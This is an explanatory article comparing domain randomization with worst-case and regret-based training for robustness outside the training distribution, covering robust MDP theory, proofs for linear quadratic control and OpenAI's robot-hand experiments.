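# Domain randomization versus worst-case training for reliable behavior outside the training distribution

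## The average-case and worst-case objectives

Domain randomization and worst-case training are two methods for training a machine-learning system to behave reliably in situations that differ from the ones it trained on. Both come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In domain randomization, developers draw the training situations at random from a wide range and train the system to do well on average. In worst-case training, or adversarial training, the system trains on situations that a search process has found it currently handles badly. Roboticists use both methods to move controllers from simulation to physical machines, and developers of language models have borrowed from both. The two methods optimize different objectives, so a successful training run supports different conclusions in each case.

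Suppose engineers want a legged robot to carry parcels across warehouse floors. Practising on the physical robot would be slow and would break machines, so they build a simulator and train there. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing the robot's next movement from its sensor readings. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward the policy collects in an episode. Here, the return might measure how far the robot gets before it falls or runs out of time.

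Nobody knows the friction of the real floor exactly. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, single out friction as hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, so the motor commands learned there can be too weak to get the real robot moving. Better measurement cannot fully solve the problem, because every simulator is an approximation and a learning algorithm can exploit features that do not exist in the world. Training on one best guess can fail badly. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopper at a single torso mass. When they changed the mass slightly, the hopper fell over as it tried to move forward.

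The obvious remedy is to train on many floors. A level is one fully specified training situation, here a simulated floor with one friction value, together with a fixed body mass, motor delay and whatever else the simulator needs. The level space is the set of all levels that training can produce, for instance those with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.0. Distribution shift is a difference between how often situations occur in training and how often they occur in deployment. For example, wet floors may be ten times as common in the warehouse as in the simulator, or the warehouse may contain something the simulator cannot produce, such as a mat that slides underfoot.

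### Average, minimum and regret

Write V(π, ℓ) for the expected return of policy π on level ℓ. (It is an expectation because sensor noise and chance make one run differ from the next.) Domain randomization needs a probability p(ℓ) for each level, and its objective is the average:

choose π to maximize Σ p(ℓ) · V(π, ℓ), summing over all levels ℓ.

In the most common version of domain randomization, the simulator draws a friction value at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The policy has to act without knowing this value. Muratore and colleagues report that robotics researchers were adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors in the mid-1990s, well before the method became popular with deep learning.

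A policy can perform well on average and still fail badly on a level with a small weight. For this reason, according to *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, domain randomization does not optimize worst-case performance. The average that developers measure during training also tends to overstate how well the policy will perform on new levels from the same distribution, because the policy was tuned on a finite sample of levels. Muratore and colleagues call this "simulation optimization bias." In expectation, the bias shrinks as the number of sampled levels grows.

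The worst-case objective does without the probabilities:

choose π to maximize the minimum of V(π, ℓ) over all levels ℓ in the level space.

This rule is called maximin. Its main theory for sequential problems is that of robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Standard planning methods treat those probabilities as exact, but they are usually estimated from limited data, and the best plan can be very sensitive to the errors. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gave each state-action pair a set of possible probabilities. The planner then looks for the policy whose minimum expected reward over those sets is highest. Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a similar scheme at about the same time in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with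 Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and journal versions of both papers followed in 2005.

The minimum can be read as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen the policy picks the probabilities that make it perform worst. To solve the game step by step, Iyengar needs to assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice at one state and time doesn't limit its later choices. For the robot, this would let the friction change at every stride to whatever value is worst at that moment, which is harsher than a fixed but unknown friction. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the version with fixed probabilities hard to solve, so they solved the harsher one and used the result as an upper bound on the worst-case cost. The bound may overstate that cost, but it takes little more computation than an ordinary plan.

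The designer still has to decide how wide the sets should be. Iyengar built them from the confidence regions of the statistical estimates, so that the guarantee holds with a probability the designer can choose. Wider sets give more confidence, but beyond a certain width the estimated probabilities no longer affect the plan. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) identifies this width for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of distance between probability distributions. If p is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the model, then at a permitted divergence of log(1/p) the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. From that width on, the planner prepares for the worst possible path, however unlikely it is.

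The third objective comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 reviewed Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions. Wald's minimax rule was to make the greatest possible loss as small as possible. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts Savage's complaint that the rule is "ultra-pessimistic" if loss just means negative income. In some cases no amount of experimentation would then change the decision. Savage therefore defined the loss of an action in a given state of the world as the best income attainable in that state minus the income the action brings. The later name for this quantity is regret. For policies and levels it reads:

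regret(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′,

and the minimax regret objective is to choose π so that its largest regret over the level space is as small as possible.

Savage's best argument for the minimax rule was that people who have to act together but disagree about the probabilities can accept it as a compromise, since it limits how bad the joint choice can look to any member. Engineers who cannot agree on how often warehouse floors are wet are in a similar position. But by 1961, Giocoli reports, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" and had turned to averaging over personal probabilities.

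Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, matched training methods to older decision rules. Domain randomization with equal weights follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no known reason to distinguish them. Training against an adversary that lowers the policy's return follows Wald's maximin. No standard training method corresponded to minimax regret, so they proposed one.

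### Three floors and three policies

A small example shows how much the objectives can differ. The robot may face a dry floor (level 1), a slick floor (level 2) or a floor with almost no grip (level 3), with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Policy P1 takes long, fast strides, P2 shuffles, and P3 walks with moderate care. Returns range from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Level 1 (0.95) | Level 2 (0.04) | Level 3 (0.01) | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
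|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.958 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.496 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.891 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

P1 has the highest average, 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.0 = 0.958. Maximin selects P2, the only policy that scores above zero on level 3. A policy's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best score among the three policies, which is 1.0 on level 1, 0.9 on level 2 and 0.1 on level 3. P1's regrets are 0, 0.7 and 0.1, P2's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and P3's are 0.1, 0 and 0.1. Minimax regret selects P3, whose largest regret is only 0.1.

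P1's lead in average score depends on the weights. If slick floors made up more than about 12 percent of the total instead of 4, with level 3 unchanged, P3 would have the higher average. The engineers would need to know the warehouse well enough to rule that out. P2's lead under maximin doesn't depend on the weights. It depends only on level 3, where no policy can do much. P2 scores 0.1 higher than P3 there, but 0.4 lower on each of the other floors, which make up 99 percent of cases. Without level 3, the minimums for P1, P2 and P3 would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and maximin would also select P3.

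The same thing happens in less artificial problems. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The adversary chooses the cabinet, one of the three is locked, and a failed attempt carries a penalty. Because the adversary can always put the bowl in the locked cabinet, the maximin robot never tries, even though the bowl would always be within reach in deployment. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) considers an investor who does not know the average return of an asset. If the plausible range includes zero, the maximin policy is never to invest, even when the investor believes a positive return is more likely.

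One fix is to discourage the adversary from choosing levels on which no policy can do well. Lanier and colleagues count a level as feasible if some policy can reach a threshold return on it, and they heavily penalize the adversary for choosing an infeasible level. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude level 3 in the floor example. However, this method requires choosing the threshold and estimating the best attainable return on every level the adversary proposes.

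Averaging can go wrong in the opposite direction. Dennis and colleagues construct a case with five levels in which one steady policy returns 75 on every level. Each of five other policies returns 0 on a different level and 100 on the remaining four. If 75 counts as success, the steady policy always succeeds, but with equal weights it averages 75 while the others average 80. No weighting makes averaging select the steady policy, because at least one of the others always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret does select it, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

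They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, under three conditions: every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap in reward between the two classes is wider than the spread within either of them, and such a policy exists. Neither averaging nor maximin guarantees this. The last condition is strong and can rarely be proven for real tasks.

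Critics of Savage's regret rule noticed early that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the rest. Suppose the floor example also has a policy P4 with returns 0, 0 and 1.0, perhaps a way of sliding that works only where there is no grip. The best return on level 3 rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The largest regrets are now 1.0 for P1, P3 and P4 and 0.9 for P2, so the choice moves from P3 to the cautious P2. A regret figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the best attainable return, which training algorithms have to approximate, for example with the return of a second agent.

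### The average over the worst few percent

Conditional value at risk, a term from finance, gives a family of objectives between the average and the minimum. For a chosen fraction ε, say 5 percent, it is a policy's average return over the levels where that policy does worst, with enough levels included that their probabilities add up to ε. It equals the ordinary average when ε is 100 percent and approaches the minimum over the levels with positive probability as ε shrinks toward zero.

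On the three floors, with ε at 5 percent, the worst cases for every policy include all of levels 2 and 3. P1 scores (0.04 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.0) / 0.05 = 0.16, P2 scores 0.42 and P3 scores 0.72. P3 stays ahead for any ε between about 1.25 and 33 percent. P2 leads below that range, where the hopeless level makes up most of the worst cases, and P1 leads above it. A rough choice of ε is therefore good enough in this example, which is a practical advantage.

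Rajeswaran and colleagues brought this objective to robot training as a softer form of maximin. Each round of their algorithm draws a batch of simulators with different physical parameters, runs the policy once in each, discards every run above the ε percentile of returns, and updates the policy on the rest. Learning was unstable when ε was small from the start, probably because training only on the worst runs gives the policy little chance to discover good ones. They therefore used all runs at first and lowered ε later. With ε at 10 percent and torso masses drawn from a bell curve, the hopper stayed upright at nearly every mass they tested, and the more cautious policy did not perform noticeably worse at any of them.

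According to *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some methods that maximize worst-case performance are too pessimistic and perform poorly in typical conditions, and conditional value at risk is one way to make them less pessimistic. Unlike maximin, conditional value at risk requires a distribution over levels. If engineers make 0.1 percent of the simulator's floors slick when the true figure is 10 percent, the worst 5 percent of simulated levels will contain too few slick floors.

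### Rare levels and levels outside the space

The slick floor in the example is rare, but it is in the level space, so the training process can produce it. Averaging gives it some weight, and maximin and minimax regret take it fully into account however rare it is. If the simulator has no mats, though, no objective defined over the level space accounts for a mat that slides away underfoot. Nilim and El Ghaoui state their guarantee for changes "within given sets". Lanier and colleagues likewise limit the worst-case guarantee to variations that the adversary can produce, and they add that using a much larger set brings back the hopeless levels and the overcautious policy.

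Situations outside the space can look ordinary. In the investment problem of Mueller and colleagues, each simulated training history has one average return, drawn at random and fixed to the end. They tested the resulting policy on a history in which the average return starts high and switches to a low value partway through. Each value was ordinary in training, but no training history contained a switch. The policy had learned to grow steadily more confident in its estimate of the average return, which was right when the average never changed. It therefore kept giving weight to the old observations long after the switch, cut its investment too slowly, and did worse as a result.

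A policy trained for minimax regret over the same kind of fixed parameters also specialized in the early value and failed to adapt. The maximin investor avoided this failure only because it never invested, and staying out of the market happens to be harmless in this problem. Changing the level space so that the average return could drift during a history did help. The policy trained this way discounted old observations and reacted much faster.

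The same paper reports a comparable effect with real prices. Its policies were trained to hedge ten kinds of financial contract, that is, to offset the contracts' risk by trading the underlying stock, and were tested on large American companies from 2016 to 2025. One set was trained with fixed volatility and the other with volatility that occasionally jumped. On four simple contracts the two did about equally well, with a slight edge for fixed volatility. On the other six, the policies trained with jumps carried less risk, often by a wide margin. In the periods with the largest swings in volatility, a simple textbook formula beat the fixed-volatility policies on five of the ten contracts. Both sets had the same objective, so the difference came from what the simulator could produce.

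A policy may still do well outside its level space. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that their hopper policy also coped with changes in physical parameters that had been held constant during training. This is an experimental finding about one method and one kind of change, and the objective did not imply it. How a neural network extends what it has learned to new inputs is a separate question that requires tests or a theory of the particular system to answer.

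### Return and safe conduct

All of these objectives are defined in terms of return, which includes only what the designers put into the reward. In a gridworld by Lanier and colleagues, for example, an agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and has to find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point for every step without finding the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary may place the goal in the lava, and under maximin it learns always to do so. The agent then learns to jump in at once, because losing 15 points is better than losing 20 in a fruitless search. Domain randomization led to the same behavior, since most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

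The agent behaved correctly according to its reward. If the lava stands for an accident that the designers wanted to prevent even at a large loss of reward, the penalty was too small. With a penalty of 100, jumping would lower the agent's total reward on every level, and an explicit constraint could forbid the jump regardless of reward. Without either, a policy with a high average or even a high minimum reward may still have accidents because they reduce its reward so little.

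## A linear controller designed from limited measurements

In the floor example, the engineers had already chosen the level space, but in practice they often measure the machine first. The measurements determine both their best guess and how wide a range around it they should consider. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves how much performance each approach loses with a given amount of data for one simple class of machines, using the linear quadratic regulator, a standard test problem in control theory.

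### The system and three designs

In this problem a list of numbers x describes the state of the machine, for example the tilt and speed of a pole that a motor has to keep upright. At each time step the controller chooses an input u, and the state changes according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. The controller is a matrix K, and it sets u = Kx. Its cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes large deviations from zero and large inputs. The designers choose the weights Q and R.

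θ stands for all the unknown entries of A and B, and C(K, θ) is the cost of controller K on system θ. K corresponds to the policy and θ to the level. Cost is return with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Returns in the floor example never fell below zero, but cost here has no upper limit. If K does not stabilize the system, the state grows forever and the average cost is infinite.

The designers do not know the true parameters, θ\*. They run N experiments with random inputs and use least squares to find the estimate θ̂ that best predicts the recorded states. They also compute a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, a region that contains θ\* with a probability they choose, such as 95 percent, provided N is large enough. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data determine the parameters precisely and wide in the others. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

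Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to use this information. Certainty equivalence treats θ̂ as exact and picks the best controller for it. Domain randomization picks the controller with the lowest average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid. The paper's version of robust control picks the controller with the smallest worst-case regret over the ellipsoid. Control engineers more often minimize the worst-case cost itself, but the paper uses regret because it simplifies the analysis.

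### One unknown number

The smallest example in the paper has one state and one unknown, a, whose true value is 1.05. B is 1, Q is 1 and R is 1,000, so the objective penalizes inputs heavily. Without control, a deviation grows by 5 percent per step. A controller u = kx multiplies it by a + k instead, so the system is stable if a + k lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the estimate is 1.01. Certainty equivalence gives k = −0.0424. The multiplier would be 0.968 on the estimated system, which is stable, but it is 1.0076 on the true system, so deviations keep growing.

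Suppose also that the data are consistent with values from 0.95 to 1.07. The table lists the controller each design produces and its cost on the true system. The last column gives the cost if the true value had been 0.97, which is as far below the estimate as the actual value is above it.

| Design | k | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite | 20 |
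| Domain randomization | −0.093 | 115 | 42 |
| Robust control, regret form | −0.101 | 113 | 46 |
| Robust control, worst-cost form | −0.142 | 120 | 67 |
| Best controller for the true a | −0.106 or −0.013 | 112 | 14 |

Domain randomization behaves much like robust control here, because a controller that left even a small part of the interval unstable would have an infinite average cost. In the floor example, the worst return was only zero, so a good average did not require avoiding it. But the last column shows that if a is 0.97, the controllers designed to handle a higher value have at least twice the cost of certainty equivalence. The worst-cost form has the highest cost because it is designed for 1.07, without regard to how much performance is lost at other values.

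### Excess cost with plenty of data

The main results concern the excess cost, the chosen controller's regret on the true system. Two matrices determine it when N is large. The Fisher information, FI, measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. The sensitivity matrix, H, measures how fast the cost on the true system rises when the controller is the best one for slightly wrong parameters. Parameter errors add substantially to the excess cost in directions where H is large and FI is small.

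For certainty equivalence with a small estimation error e, the excess cost is roughly proportional to eᵀHe. The typical size of e in each direction follows from FI⁻¹/N, so on average the excess is proportional to tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. With d unknown parameters, the leading terms of the three bounds, leaving out constants, are:

- certainty equivalence: tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N
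- domain randomization: tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N
- robust control: d · ‖H·FI⁻¹‖ / N

The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. According to a lower bound that Fujinami and colleagues adapt from earlier work, no procedure that turns the data into a controller can beat the rate tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N by more than a constant factor.

If d = 3 and H·FI⁻¹ is diagonal with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, its trace is 6 and d times its norm is 12. The leading terms are therefore 6/N for certainty equivalence and domain randomization, and 12/N for robust control. If these terms were exact, reaching an excess of 0.01 would take 600 experiments with domain randomization and 1,200 with robust control. With eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2 the terms would be equal, and with 6, 0 and 0 robust control's term would be three times as large. In general, the ratio of robust control's term to domain randomization's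 lies between 1 and d, and it is largest when nearly all the error that degrades control lies in one direction.

The difference comes from the geometry of the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's squared half-width must grow roughly in proportion to d for it to contain θ\* with a fixed probability. Robust control is designed for the point with the largest regret, which lies at the far end of the direction that adds the most regret, and this gives 3 × 4. For a uniform draw from the ellipsoid, the variance in each direction is the squared half-width divided by d + 2, so the factor d nearly cancels and the result is proportional to 4 + 1 + 1.

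The missing constants are large. At 95 percent confidence, and ignoring parts that shrink faster than 1/N, the full bounds in this example are about 142/N for certainty equivalence, 771/N for domain randomization and 1,712/N for robust control. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization improve at the same rate, but the proofs do not show that they perform equally well. Some of the fivefold gap between their bounds may come from looseness in the proof.

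The result for domain randomization also depends on narrowing the training distribution as data accumulate, because the bound includes a term for that distribution's variance. If developers keep the same range of simulated systems however much they measure, that term stays constant, and the bound no longer guarantees that the excess cost approaches zero.

### Little data

Each bound holds only after a minimum number of experiments, which the paper calls the burn-in time. This number depends on a matrix P that describes the lowest attainable cost and is large for systems that are hard to control. Leaving out factors common to all three designs, the burn-in time grows with ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence and with the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² for robust control. Here r is a distance around the true system such that any set of systems within it includes one whose best controller stabilizes all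 the others.

If r is large, a coarse estimate is enough to find a stabilizing controller. In the example with one unknown, a general theorem guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³, but a direct calculation gives r = 0.75, because one controller can stabilize every value of a from 0.3 to 1.8. The second condition is then trivial. ‖P‖ is 112, so the comparison is between 112⁴, about 160 million, and 112¹⁰, about 3 × 10²⁰. Neither is a realistic forecast of how many experiments engineers need. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they are at best weak evidence about which design becomes reliable first.

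The proven burn-in time for domain randomization is even longer than for certainty equivalence, although averaging over the interval kept the controller from failing in the example. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that, when the ellipsoid is wide, the controller with the best average performance performs very badly close to θ\* and well elsewhere. They conjecture that the true burn-in time lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence.

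Their simulations fit the conjecture. The system had three states, and two of its three natural modes of motion grew slowly without control. All 18 entries of A and B were unknown. Over 500 random repetitions, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did. As data accumulated, the median excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust control and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence, so the case for robust control is strongest when designers have little data.

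The robust controller in this test was approximate because the program considered only 30 points from the ellipsoid. Thirty points cannot cover the extremes of an 18-dimensional region, so an exact worst-case design might have been more cautious. The domain randomization program also took a shortcut by leaving out, at each step, the sampled systems that the current controller failed to stabilize, so the final controller did not have to stabilize all of them.

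The same team also simulated a nonlinear system, a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. The controller replanned its actions at every step, either for the estimated pendulum or for the average of 15 pendulums drawn from a ball around the estimate. Across 100 repetitions, averaging performed better when data were scarce, and the two methods improved at the same rate as data increased. The test included no robust controller, so it supports averaging over trusting the estimate but does not compare averaging with designing for the worst case.

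A test on hardware has the same limitation. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) used coarse estimates of the physical parameters of a small motor-driven pendulum. The controller trained on a range of values around those estimates kept the pendulum upright more often than the one designed as if the estimates were exact.

### Finding the controller, and how wide the spread can be

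The bounds assume the designers can find the controller that minimizes each objective. For robust control this is hard even in linear problems, and the usual methods scale poorly. Domain randomization allows gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This method repeatedly adjusts K in the direction that lowers the average cost. The policy-gradient paper proved that it reaches the best controller for a finite sample of systems, provided the systems are very similar. In the paper's numerical trials, differences between systems caused failures only where no single controller could stabilize them all.

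That paper also tested an objective between the average and the worst case, the entropic risk (1/t)·log E[exp(t·C)]. It approaches the average cost as t goes to zero and the worst cost as t goes to infinity, so t has a role like that of ε in conditional value at risk. Gradient descent worked on this objective in a trial with t = 1, but the paper gives no proof for it.

Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, proved that gradient descent on the averaging problem also reaches the optimum when it draws new systems at every step, again if the systems are similar enough. With the same computing budget, drawing new systems gave better and more consistent controllers than using a fixed sample.

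Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, developed an algorithm that evaluates the current controller on every sampled system, solves for an improved one, and moves part of the way toward it. They proved that some step size always keeps all the sampled systems stable. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a suitable step also lowers the average cost every time, and the controllers approach points where the gradient is zero. Their proof of fast convergence to the best controller also assumes gradient dominance, which means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal cost. The algorithm must start from a controller that stabilizes every sampled system. The results do not establish how the final controller performs on a true system outside the sample.

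Some spreads are too wide for any such controller. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example of a system whose multiplier a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed k brings both 1.1 + k and −1.1 + k between −1 and 1, so the cost is infinite under both averaging and worst-case design. A controller with one step of memory can stabilize both systems by setting u to −0.21 times the previous state. However, if the designers know how strongly the motor acts but not in which direction, there are systems that no linear controller can stabilize in both cases, however much memory it has. Changing the objective would not help with these systems, and the designers would need a nonlinear controller or an experiment that reveals the direction.

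Some systems need a lot of data however the controller is designed. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied machines whose controllers receive only noisy, partial measurements of the state. They proved a lower bound on excess cost for every algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller. The bound is high for several systems that control theorists have long known to be fragile, meaning that small errors in the model ruin the controller. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing experiments that reveal the parameters the task is most sensitive to, and designing the machine itself to be easier to learn.

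The formulas 6/N and 12/N also do not settle the comparison between domain randomization and robust control. Robust control's term is an upper bound, and nobody has proved that its excess cost must be that high. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the gap is real, because a design for the worst point should depend on the direction that raises the cost most. Their proof for domain randomization requires a linear system and a distribution centered on an estimate that is already good.

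The proofs also assume that the true system belongs to the family the designers are fitting, so that with enough data the ellipsoid almost certainly contains it. A robot with joint friction that no choice of A and B can reproduce is outside that family. More experiments would then shrink the ellipsoid around the best linear approximation, and the guarantee would not cover the robot. Fujinami and colleagues note that roboticists value domain randomization largely because it copes with such modeling errors, but leave a theory of that ability to future work.

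## OpenAI's robot hand and the widening of simulation

The proofs for linear controllers do not cover a robot that finds objects with a webcam or turns a block between its fingers. Roboticists had been using domain randomization on such robots for years before those proofs appeared. According to Muratore and colleagues, the methods that followed the noise experiments of the 1990s change the simulator's own parameters, and researchers in computer vision and walking robots did much to popularize these methods.

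### Random textures and a pushed puck

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single webcam image. Labeled photographs are slow to collect, so they used rendered images, which they did not try to make lifelike. Each image had different lighting, a slightly different camera position, up to ten irrelevant objects, and surfaces covered in random colors, gradients or checker patterns. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, a real photograph would be another variation.

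The network learned from images labeled with the correct position, so position error, rather than return, measures its performance. On 480 real photographs the error averaged about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Variety in training helped mainly against the kinds of change it included. With fewer than 1,000 textures, accuracy on real images fell sharply. Even with random textures, leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects were present, though it barely changed the error for an object alone on the table. The irrelevant objects did not have to match the real ones exactly. A detector trained on a can of Spam surrounded by geometric shapes guided the robot to the can in 9 of 10 trials among other food items.

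High-quality textures are a better choice than crude ones when they are available. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found that they worked much better than computer-generated patterns for locating a cube, possibly because they varied more.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its default) and the friction of the puck (from 0.1 to 5), and made little effort to calibrate the simulator. Some policies carried information from one step to the next, and others reacted only to the current situation.

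| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last 8 steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

With so few trials, the gaps between the three randomized policies are uncertain, but the policy trained without randomization clearly failed. Some parameters mattered much more than others. Keeping the time between actions fixed during training reduced real-world success to 29 percent, and leaving out simulated sensor noise reduced it to 25 percent, while fixing the masses of the arm segments reduced it only to 64 percent.

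Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the policy with memory still succeeded 91 percent of the time. The packet reduced friction, which had already varied fiftyfold in training, so the situation was only partly unfamiliar.

### A hand that turns a block

Several of the same researchers then applied the method to a harder problem at the AI company OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a five-fingered robot hand that had been on sale since 2005 but that few people had controlled well. The hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations.

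OpenAI's simulator was a rough approximation. It drove the joints directly, whereas the real hand uses tendons, and it treated soft contact surfaces as rigid. The team varied the block's size by up to 5 percent, friction by up to 30 percent and masses by up to 50 percent. They also added effects the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delays, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block.

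With all of this in training, the real hand completed a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials. Without any randomization, the median was 0. Leaving out only the physics randomization gave a median of 2, as did leaving out only the added effects. The policy trained with everything ranged from 1 rotation to 50 on the real hand, and its median in simulation was 50. Randomization therefore narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it. Reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization and about 3 years without it.

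Some failures came from things the training had left out. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. The team also tried a sphere but never got more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized any parameters that affect rolling.

### Ranges that widen with success

A year later the team reran the same block-turning policy, and its median had dropped from 13 to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, presume that changes to both the hardware and the simulation caused the drop. People had spent months adjusting the original ranges to a particular setup. For the harder task of solving a Rubik's Cube, the team wanted an algorithm to set them.

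Their method, automatic domain randomization, gives every parameter a lower and an upper limit. At the start both limits equal the calibrated value, so the level space contains a single level. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one parameter at random, for example the size of the cube, and one of its two limits.
2. It fixes the parameter at that limit, draws all the others from their current ranges, runs the policy and records the number of successes.
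3. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the limit moves outward by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the limit moves inward.

Between these tests, the policy trains on levels drawn uniformly from the current ranges. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², although gravity on Earth is always close to 9.8.

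The objective is still an average, so good results can offset bad ones, although the tests at the limits somewhat resemble a search for the worst case. Each test deliberately sets only one parameter to an extreme, so a cube that is at once the largest, the heaviest and the most slippery may never come up. However, a range stops growing where the policy starts to fail, which keeps out many of the hopeless settings that an adversary would choose.

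Akkaya and colleagues first compared automatic with manual randomization on the block task, using equal training times and the same network. In simulation, tested on the manually chosen levels, the two policies scored about the same, averaging 40.5 successes with automatic randomization and 42.5 with manual. On the real hand, the automatic policy averaged 13.3 successes and the manual policy 2.7, a difference the simulated scores did not predict. A much longer automatic run averaged 32.0 on the real hand, with a median of 42, but this gain came from more training as well as wider randomization ranges.

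Gradually widening the randomization ranges also sped up learning. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges improved more slowly, and they took longer when the ranges were wider.

### Solving the cube

A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the neural networks only had to track the cube and move it. Each policy had ten trials, and in each one the hand had to perform a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. By symmetry, this is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. Completing half of the sequence corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns.

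| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average successful moves | Half completed | All completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

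The best result on the full scramble was two successes in ten attempts, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. The policy had trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. A trial counted as a failure if the hand dropped the cube, although OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), notes that someone could put the cube back and let the hand continue.

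The effect of randomization is clearest in the camera network, which estimates the cube's orientation. The network trained without randomization was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, while the one trained with it was off by 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The researchers also disturbed the hand in ways they had not trained it to handle. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still turned faces and flipped the cube under all these conditions. OpenAI reported that it managed most moves but performed below its best.

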